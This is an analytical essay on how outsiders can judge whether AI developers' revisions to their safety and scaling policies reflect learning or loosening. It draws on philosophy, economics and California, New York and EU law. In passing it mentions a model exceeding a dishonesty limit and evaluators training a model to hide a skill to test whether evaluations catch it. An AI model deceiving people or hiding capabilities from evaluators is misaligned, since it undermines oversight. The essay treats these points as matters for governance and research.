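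Lakatos's distinction between progressive and degenerating changes suggests looking for new commitments that could visibly fail, where an outsider can say what would count as failure and by when. Anthropic's promise to publish a Risk Report every three to six months passes this test because anyone can check the date. Its Roadmap also includes a goal to keep comprehensive records of its critical development work and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people or models. That could be very valuable, but an outsider could not tell whether the records were comprehensive. Developers can also choose goals they are already close to meeting.

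Decoupling originally meant a gap between rules and behaviour, so the developer's later conduct also matters. The best evidence is a decision in which the developer followed the new rule to its own disadvantage. An outsider can also test predictions that follow from the developer's reasons. Karnofsky argued that Anthropic's staff could report risk more honestly if a finding of high risk no longer led to a halt. If he was right, Anthropic should now be more willing to conclude that a model has crossed a threshold. In June 2026, it admitted that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, which fits the prediction, but judged that the model had not crossed the weapons threshold. Evidence from later conduct may come too late to be useful.

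### The criteria applied to five revisions

The table applies these checks to five revisions. "Unknown" means no public information answers the question. The row on weakenings uses Zhu's strict count.

| | Anthropic 2.0 | Anthropic 2.2 | Anthropic 3.0 | OpenAI 2 | Google DeepMind 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions stated beforehand | Only that some tests were placeholders | None | Competitor clause, not used | Only for adding risks | Unknown |
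| New, checkable evidence | Some | None, only an argument | Some on tests, little on rivals | Little | None known |
| Changes that cost the developer | Yes | None | Some | Some | Yes |
| Timing | No model needed ASL-3 | Eight days before ASL-3 applied | Two weeks after a hard decision on a threshold | Three months before the first High model | Unknown |
| Weakenings fully identified | 26 of 47 | Redline shows the edit | 13 of 56 | 11 of 30 | 0 of 17 |
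| Substitute for what was dropped | Partial | None | Partial | Partial | None known |
| Consent outside management | Unknown | Board, with Trust consulted | Board, with Trust consulted | Unknown | Unknown |
| Promises that could visibly fail | Some | None | Yes | Few | Few |
| Later conduct | Favourable | Unknown | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| Overall | Leans towards learning | Leans slightly towards loosening | Loosening on the pause, some learning elsewhere | Too close to call | Too little known |

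Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy looks more like learning than its 47 weakenings would suggest. Anthropic made the revision when no model was about to trigger the stricter safeguards, added a threshold that restricted its own research, and later applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 without proof that the model required it. This judgment doesn't apply to every change, and the wider competitor clause would look much more like loosening if judged on its own.

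Version 2.2, by contrast, scores surprisingly low for the smallest and best disclosed of the five revisions. Most of the checks reveal little when a company edits one footnote, so the timing matters a lot. The timing counts against learning, but preparing to apply a standard for the first time could also expose a badly drafted footnote, so an outsider might give it a ratio of 0.4 rather than something lower. With 1.5 for the redline and 1.2 for an argument about danger rather than cost, the final odds are 0.72, or 42% for learning, though these figures are also invented.

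Private information about whether Anthropic's controls already satisfied the old footnote could change that result substantially. Suppose there is a 75% chance that they did if Anthropic was correcting a drafting mistake, but only a 15% chance if it was loosening the policy. Evidence that they did would have a likelihood ratio of 5 and raise the probability of learning to 78%. Evidence that they didn't would lower it to about 17%. The Safeguards Report from that week might contain this evidence, so seeing it would be far more useful than further argument about the wording.

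Anthropic's openness about version 3.0 is better evidence of its honesty than of its reasons for dropping the pause. The company points out that it could have defined the higher safety levels so that they were easy to meet, but says this "would undermine the intended spirit" of the policy. That option would have attracted a company mainly concerned with appearances, since it could have kept the pause commitment and avoided months of criticism. Anthropic deserves credit for rejecting it. But the company already had a competitor clause, and it rewrote the policy without claiming that any rival had triggered that clause.

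OpenAI's revision is the hardest to judge, because its conduct has often been better than its text. It applied High safeguards as a precaution and paused training when no rule clearly required it, but it also read one of its own safeguard requirements more narrowly than critics thought the wording allowed. In the Beta, OpenAI acknowledged that its list of risks was "almost certainly not exhaustive" and had a dedicated programme for finding and adding new kinds. Stelling and colleagues found no comparable commitment in version 2. OpenAI therefore gave up a planned way of expanding its list in the same revision that removed persuasion, which weighs against the revision.

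Google DeepMind presented version 3.0 as a strengthening, and its new threshold for manipulation does place a real burden on the company. Nevertheless, the company has the worst result for disclosing weakenings. Stelling and colleagues add that version 2.0 had two cybersecurity thresholds with quantitative benchmarks, which the company merged into a single definition. Three of the company's cells are marked "unknown" and two more "none known". An outsider could reasonably count these entries against the company, because a company that had learned something would have a reason to explain it. But the penalty should be small, because large companies tend to publish little about internal decisions whatever their motives, and a heavy penalty would mostly measure how much they publish.

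### Can existing grades do this job?

Researchers have built detailed grading schemes for these policies, and grading a policy again after each revision is an obvious way to detect loosening. Stelling and colleagues did this for xAI and Google DeepMind, and several of the companies' scores fell. Their scheme is better than the table above in two ways. They give a quotation and a reason for every score, so others can dispute it, and they chose the criteria from established risk management before seeing how any company would revise its policy.

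However, a total score can hide the change that matters most. A developer that dropped its pause commitment but added a risk committee, an internal audit and a whistleblowing policy might score higher than before. Stelling and colleagues' individual scores are therefore more useful than their totals for telling learning from loosening, although they measure whether a commitment exists more than how good it is.

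Few of the nine checks have had a proper test. Zhu's coders agreed well on the direction of a change but not on whether the developer had announced it, and nobody has published agreement figures for judgements about evidence, substitutes or timing. A simple way to test the checks would be to give several people the same revisions, with the companies' names removed, and see how often their answers matched. Frequent disagreement would show that the checks were too vague to use, though agreement would not prove the answers right.

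Stelling and colleagues suggest one further criterion, which would make the others easier to apply. A developer should state its risk tolerance, meaning the greatest probability and severity of harm it is prepared to accept, and link each capability threshold to it. Outsiders could then see whether a revision corrected an estimate while keeping the same tolerance, or accepted more risk. All twelve developers scored below 25% on defining a tolerance that outsiders could verify.

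### What if the first version was too strict?

A developer that writes rules for unfamiliar dangers has good reason to make them stricter than its best guess, so honest corrections would mostly relax them. Suppose it makes every rule one notch stricter than it thinks necessary, and that a third of its guesses were right, a third were one notch too strict, and a third were one notch too lax. With the added margin, the rules based on the lax guesses are exactly right and the other two thirds are too strict. Once the evidence came in, the developer would relax those two thirds and tighten none, without loosening anything in the sense used here.

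The direction of a revision is therefore weak evidence by itself. But a safety margin exists because of uncertainty, so a developer that removes it should be able to show that the uncertainty has shrunk. Anthropic removed its sixfold buffer in 2024 because it could not measure one reliably, which is nearly the opposite reason. It justifies no longer claiming that six was the right number, but it doesn't show that a smaller margin was safe.

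It is also doubtful that the early policies were too strict overall. Pistillo reviewed the criticism of them in January 2025 and sorted it into three complaints: the policies were not specific enough, covered too few risks, and were too hard for outsiders to verify. This is only modest evidence, because critics who worry about catastrophic risk were unlikely to complain of too much caution. A developer that thinks its first version was too cautious could name the rules that had a margin and say how large each margin was.

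### Anyone can write a good explanation

Companies employ capable people who can give a persuasive reason for almost any decision. If a developer that is loosening its policy can explain a revision as well as one that is learning, the quality of the explanation is almost no evidence of which is happening. A longer explanation shouldn't count for more either.

An outsider can learn more from a developer's reason for relaxing a rule when the same reason would also require the developer to do something inconvenient. Anthropic argued in 2025 that employees stealing a model added little risk because the main danger lay in jailbreaks. A company that believed this should put more effort into preventing jailbreaks than it otherwise would, and an outsider can look for signs that it did. Anthropic's strong ASL-3 defences against jailbreaks are some evidence in its favour, although it was already working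 on them before it changed the footnote. If a developer applies a reason only to the rule it wanted to relax, an outsider should give that reason little weight.

### What outsiders can't see

Stelling and colleagues point out that a company can improve its internal practice while simplifying its public document, so a developer that had become safer could do badly on the nine checks. This seriously limits any conclusion about how dangerous a company is. It matters less for judging the public commitment, because outsiders rely on what the company has promised and can't rely on precautions they don't know about.

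Some of the private record could also become public. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic promised to commission an outside review about once a year of whether it had followed the policy's main procedures. Reviewers could establish when the company finished its tests, who approved a change, and whether the board saw the required reports, which would help with the checks on timing and consent. They would not judge whether a safety decision was right.

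Employees are another possible source of evidence. In March 2026, Anthropic published an updated policy on reporting breaches, which added more reporting channels and a way for staff to ask informally about possible violations. If staff can raise concerns safely and the company publishes what they report, a year without complaints is mild evidence of compliance. If the company doesn't publish them, a lack of known complaints is nearly worthless as evidence, because outsiders would see the same thing whether or not employees had complained.

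### When evidence and pressure arrive together

Testing a powerful new model shows its developer what the old thresholds got wrong, which is a reason to revise the rules. But every week of delay costs money, so the developer also has a reason to want weaker ones. A revision that coincides with a new model is therefore weaker evidence of loosening than it looks. In the invented example at the start, accounting for this raised the probability of learning, as opposed to loosening, from 43% to 60%.

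Learning can be easier to tell from loosening when a company had either a commercial motive or grounds for thinking its rule was mistaken, but not both. When Anthropic lengthened its testing interval in 2024, no model was close to needing stricter safeguards, so its complaint about rushed tests is easier to believe. By contrast, when xAI released a model that exceeded its limit on dishonesty, it had a clear commercial reason to avoid the limit and published no evidence that the limit was mistaken.

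An outsider can also look at which rules the developer re-examined. If testing a new model had shown the developer that its thresholds were unreliable, it would have reason to question all of them, including the ones the model had comfortably passed. If it found a fault only in the rule that would have blocked a release, loosening is the more likely explanation.

A developer that wants to be believed can separate the two causes itself by applying the old rule to the model it is about to release and the new rule only to later models. Anthropic could have done this in May 2025 by holding Opus 4 to the original footnote on insiders. If its controls already met that standard, this would have taken almost no extra effort.

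## What do these disputes show about rules that their author can amend?

A developer that holds its next model to an old rule does so by choice and can change its mind before the release. In chapter 26 of *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes argued that a rule of this kind does not bind its author at all. He wrote that "he that is bound to himself only is not bound", and that sovereigns are not subject to their own laws, since they can free themselves from any law by repealing it.

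The argument depends on who can release someone from a promise. If a builder promises a customer to finish a roof by June, only the customer can release the builder. A scaling policy looks like such a promise because the developer addresses it to the public, but the developer keeps the power to release itself.

People sometimes manage to bind themselves, but the social theorist Jon Elster concluded in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) that a firm resolution isn't enough. They have to set up something in the outside world that will act on them later. Ulysses relied on his crew, who tied him to the mast and had orders to tighten the ropes if he begged to be freed. They had wax in their ears so that they couldn't hear the song. Anthropic employees reportedly compared their policy to the mast, but that comparison leaves out the crew. The board that approves changes to the policy belongs to the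 company and hears the same arguments about rivals as the executives do.

Elster grew more doubtful about the idea in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000). He argued that people who write constitutions often want to bind others rather than themselves, and that constraints strong enough to resist temptation will also hold in an emergency nobody foresaw. Both problems affect scaling policies. For example, Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy, did not work there when the company made the pause commitment.

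### How a sincere promise fails

Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) that a planner can abandon a good plan without having been dishonest or learned anything. In one of their examples, a government wants nobody to build on a flood plain, so it announces that it will not pay for flood defences. But if people build there anyway, the government's best course is to protect them, and people who foresee this will build. Economists call such a plan time-inconsistent because it is the best plan when the government adopts it but not when the time comes to carry it out.

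A pause commitment can fail in the same way. Suppose a firm promises to pause if a dangerous model arrives before its safeguards are ready, and puts the chance of this at 25%. The figures are invented, and amounts are in millions of dollars.

- The promise earns the firm 30 in recruits and goodwill, provided that people expect the firm to keep it.
- A pause would cost 100 in lost business.
- The firm cares about safety, and values the harm a pause would prevent at 40. The net cost of pausing is therefore 60.

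On the day of the promise, the firm expects to gain 30 − (0.25 × 60) = 15 by making and keeping it. It would gain nothing by staying silent, so it makes the promise and intends to keep it.

Two years later the dangerous model arrives. The firm already has the 30, so only the net cost of 60 still matters, and it releases the model. The firm has learned nothing new about the danger and cares about safety as much as before. Outsiders who foresee this at the start won't believe the promise, so the firm never earns the 30. It would have been better off if it had been unable to change its mind.

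If breaking the promise also carried a penalty above 60, such as a fine or a wave of resignations, the firm would pause and so never incur the penalty. The penalty needed rises with the sales that a pause would lose. If the firm would lose 400 in sales instead of 100, it would break its promise if the penalty were below 360.

A firm that can amend its own policy can avoid most of the penalty for breaking a promise in it. Suppose that breaking the promise would do the firm 100 units of harm, but rewriting the policy first would do only 10, through bad publicity. The firm would rewrite the policy, and a larger penalty for a breach would not change that choice.

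Bad publicity may hurt a real company far more than that. Anthropic angered people who had relied on its pause commitment by removing it. But the company went ahead, so it presumably expected that keeping the commitment would do more harm, either to its business or, as it argued, to safety.

The example also shows that a developer may have been sincere when it made a promise and still be loosening its policy when it withdraws that promise. An outsider can't conclude from the withdrawal that the developer was lying at the start.

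### Thresholds that no model has reached

A developer can also change what a rule requires without editing it, because nobody can settle in advance how a rule applies to things that don't exist yet. The sociologist David Bloor developed this idea in *Wittgenstein, Rules and Institutions* (1997), using an example from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. A pupil who has been taught to count in twos does it correctly up to 1,000, then writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012. When the teacher objects, the pupil says he went on in the same way. The teacher can explain the rule again, but the pupil can misread the explanation too. For Bloor, 1,002 is the right answer because of an institution, the shared practice of people who count and correct each other's counting.

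Very few people have practice applying a capability threshold. OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology concerns whether a model gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. If a model gives excellent advice on four of the five stages but the novice gets stuck on the fifth, it is arguable whether the model meets the threshold, and somebody will have to decide when this happens with a real model. If only the developer can decide, whatever seems right to the developer is right, and Wittgenstein thought that in such a situation we can no longer talk about "right".

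That doesn't make such rules meaningless. Judges often apply old statutes to new inventions, but they have to give reasons, the losing side can argue back, and a higher court can overrule them. When OpenAI read its misalignment safeguards narrowly in February 2026, outside critics objected, but none could overrule it.

Testing the model may not settle the matter either. In *Changing Order* (1985), the sociologist Harry Collins described a circular problem he called the experimenters' regress. Around 1970, the physicist Joseph Weber reported that he had detected gravitational waves with large aluminium bars. Other groups built detectors and found nothing. Physicists needed a good detector to find out whether there were waves to detect, but they could not tell whether a detector was good without already knowing the answer.

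Capability evaluations can be circular in the same way. If a model passes the score that a developer chose as a warning, either the model is dangerous or the test is a poor guide to danger, and the developer needs another measure of danger to find out which. Anthropic had this difficulty with its biology tests. A developer in this position has to use one uncertain result to judge both whether the model crossed the threshold and whether the threshold was well drawn, and if it would rather not pause, it can always decide that the threshold was badly drawn.

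Physicists got out of the circle partly by calibration. They fed artificial pulses of known strength into the detectors and found that Weber's method of analysis was worse at detecting them than his critics' method. Weber objected that real waves might not resemble the pulses. Collins took this to show that calibration could not settle the dispute by itself, while the philosopher Allan Franklin argued that physicists had good reasons to reject Weber's results.

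Evaluators could do something similar by training a model to hide a known but harmless skill and checking whether their tests find it. They could also write down what each score would mean before anyone sees the scores. A developer could still argue that its threshold was wrong, but it would have to explain why it changed its mind after seeing the results.

### For and against flexible rules

A policy that nobody can change will eventually be wrong. It may require a useless test or, more seriously, fail to cover a new danger. Williams and Freund welcome Anthropic's continued revisions for this reason, and think the industry should not settle too early on one approach.

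In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) describe a similar trade-off for governments. Specific rules give companies certainty and are easier to enforce, but they go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking. Broad principles, such as a duty to make systems safe, adapt better but cost more to enforce. The chapter recommends starting mostly with principles, because the risks are poorly understood and developers are best placed to invent new safety practices.

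That supports flexible policies, but only under certain conditions. Schuett and colleagues assume that developers' incentives are not aligned with the public interest, so they want regulators and third parties to closely monitor how companies apply the principles. They also expect the rules to become more specific over time. Developers that can amend their own policies have flexibility without close oversight, and several have made their rules less specific. Google DeepMind removed the figure from its threshold for AI research, xAI dropped its numerical limit on dishonesty, and Anthropic replaced many required controls with a "strong argument". They may have learned from experience that the old figures were arbitrary, but a company that relies on judgement instead of figures needs more outside oversight.

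Legislators deciding whether to regulate and engineers deciding whether to take a job also need to know what a company will do in two years' time. A policy that the company can rewrite at will shows only what it intends today. Stelling and colleagues suggest that current frameworks may work better as tools for companies' internal work on risk than as a way for outsiders to hold them to account. A developer could use a separate document for each purpose, keeping a detailed manual that it edits whenever it learns something and a short list of commitments that it has made hard to change.

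### What the law adds

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million) to publish a framework and comply with it. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* (Public.Law), a developer that makes a "material modification" must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It can therefore change its framework before explaining why, and it needs nobody's approval. DLA Piper (2025) notes that the act does not define "material modification".

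A company that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of at most $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it, according to the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). The maximum is less than a day's revenue for the smallest company in this group. Legislators had lowered it from $10 million, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. The act has no rule for counting violations, so a breach lasting several months might count once or many times. Stelling and colleagues add that the legal definition of a violation is itself unclear.

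Even a small penalty partly answers Hobbes, because someone outside the company can now enforce the promise. The act also protects employees who work on serious safety risks if they report a violation to the Attorney General. But it deters developers from breaking a promise much more than from withdrawing it. Once a developer has removed a commitment from its framework, the Attorney General can no longer enforce it. Employees can then report only a specific and substantial danger to the public, which is harder to establish than a broken rule.

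The European Union's code of practice is stricter about revisions. Developers sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act. Zhu writes that signatories must explain in a changelog how and why each update changed the framework, and must send the update to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these models, within five business days. METR (2025) has written a sample framework based on the code, with separate sections on what triggers a reassessment and on the changelog.

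A bigger difference is that the code sets a standard for the framework's content. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, the framework must be "state-of-the-art" and is meant to ensure that systemic risks are acceptable. California enforces what a developer has written, so a weaker framework is easier to comply with. Under the code, the AI Office could object that a weakened framework isn't good enough. The AI Act also allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. However, signatories set their own criteria for acceptable risk. They also don't have to publish more than summaries of their frameworks, and those only where necessary, so the public might never see the changelog.

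New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and its duties closely follow California's. The law firm Davis Polk notes that, among other duties, developers must comply with their own frameworks and publish a justification for material changes. Amendments signed in March 2026 cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

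New York differs in giving its Department of Financial Services broad rulemaking power, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The department might be able to define a material change, or specify what a justification must contain, without a new statute. Both state laws may be short-lived. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reported in March that the White House was urging Congress to override state AI laws.

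It is unclear whether the penalties in California's SB 53 also apply to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, because Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties. The law defines a framework as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, and the scaling policy fits that description whatever Anthropic calls it. No court is known to have ruled on the question.

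Anthropic can amend the legal document too. On 8 July 2026 it made the scaling policy's threshold for automated AI research harder to reach, and 16 days later it revised the compliance framework. In the framework's changelog, which Zhu reproduces, Anthropic wrote that the revision was "to align with updates" to the scaling policy. It thus justified changing one of its documents by citing its own change to another. Anthropic had given a fuller reason in the scaling policy, but a regulator who read only the framework's changelog would not see it.

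### Do penalties make promises vaguer?

A developer that risks a fine for breaking a promise has a reason to word it so that nobody can prove a breach. It could replace a promise that is easy to check, such as "we will finish these five tests before release", with one that is nearly impossible to break, such as "we will test as appropriate". If penalties have this effect, they could leave outsiders with less to rely on than before.

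The dates suggest that penalties did not cause most of the vagueness. OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had all made commitments vaguer before SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025, though they may have been preparing for laws they expected. In Zhu's count, weakenings fell slightly as a share of changes to existing commitments after SB 53 took effect, from 78% in versions published before 2026 to 72% in later ones. The mix of companies also changed, so the fall doesn't show that the law helped.

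More direct evidence comes from a commitment that Anthropic moved from its scaling policy to its compliance framework. In version 2.2 of the policy, Anthropic promised to develop plans for security audits. It expected these to include independent checks of its risk assessments, an audit of a sample of its controls, and regular tests by "industry-renowned" experts. The compliance framework states that Anthropic's controls are "regularly tested and independently reviewed", and lists some general methods. The new text is less specific about who does the testing and what they examine, but it describes a current practice rather than a plan.

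One commitment can't establish a pattern, so a fairer test would compare everything Anthropic and OpenAI promise in both their legal and voluntary documents. For now, there is slightly better evidence that companies treat the legal minimum as a target, as Microsoft did when it moved to yearly discussions of its framework.

### Possible remedies

Zhu proposes that laws require developers to list every material change to a commitment and say whether it strengthens or weakens that commitment, in a form that readers can check against the text. This would take little work. Even for Anthropic's largest revision, the list would probably have been much shorter than the account the company published. Such a list would especially help auditors, who compare a company's conduct with its current policy and so may unknowingly accept every unannounced weakening as their new baseline.

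Zhu would accept a redline as meeting this duty, but readers of the redline Zhu traced had to work out the direction of two changes themselves. Developers could also leave a change off the list by deciding that it wasn't material. Requiring them to list every altered figure, deadline and verb of obligation would leave less to their judgement. But even a perfect list would not make a promise harder to withdraw, as Anthropic showed when it openly announced the end of its pause commitment.

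A long enough notice period would make the promise hold. Kydland and Prescott suggested that Congress pass rules for economic policy that would take effect only after two years, so that nobody could use them to escape a present difficulty. In the invented example, suppose the pause would last six months at a net cost of 10 a month, or 60 in total. If the firm had to give five months' notice before loosening its policy, loosening it would also cost 60, with 50 for the months it still had to pause and 10 in bad publicity. With any longer notice, breaking the promise would cost more than keeping it.

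A firm that saw the pause coming could give notice early, but outsiders would at least be warned. The delay should apply only to loosening, so that a developer could tighten a rule at once. For changes that loosen some requirements and tighten others, the longer notice is the safer default. A real emergency would need an exception, preferably one that someone outside the company had to approve.

American consumer law provides another way to protect people who relied on the old version. Gateway Learning promised customers not to share their personal information, then rewrote its privacy policy and applied the new terms to information it already held. The Federal Trade Commission took action in 2004, and the settlement barred the company from making such changes retroactively without customers' consent, though it could still set new terms for new customers. A similar rule for AI developers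 would let them change the safeguards for future models, but not for one already in training.

The most direct answer to Hobbes is to require an outside party's consent before a developer can weaken its commitments, because that party could refuse to release the developer from them. Companies that issue bonds already accept a similar limit, since they usually need the agreement of enough bondholders to weaken the protections in the contract. A developer could give a regulator or an independent trust this kind of veto over a few central commitments. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the board has so far only consulted, is an obvious candidate.

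A veto has drawbacks too. Its holders might block a sensible correction, because people would blame them for an accident but hardly notice if a bad rule stayed in force. A developer that expected a veto might also promise less. Both are reasons to limit the veto to commitments whose purpose is unlikely to change, such as not releasing a model until its safeguards are ready, and to leave testing methods to the developer.

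Independent review would help with the experimenters' regress if reviewers decided whether a model had crossed a threshold before the developer could propose changing that threshold. Few companies have even an internal check of this kind. Stelling and colleagues scored seven of the twelve developers zero on involving internal auditors. Anthropic argues that wide external review is not yet feasible because no well-established organisations exist to carry it out. Williams and Freund reply that a commitment to work with such organisations would help to create them by showing demand.

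Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to place outside evaluators inside their companies. These evaluators could do much of this work if they can see a model's results before its release and publish findings the company disputes.
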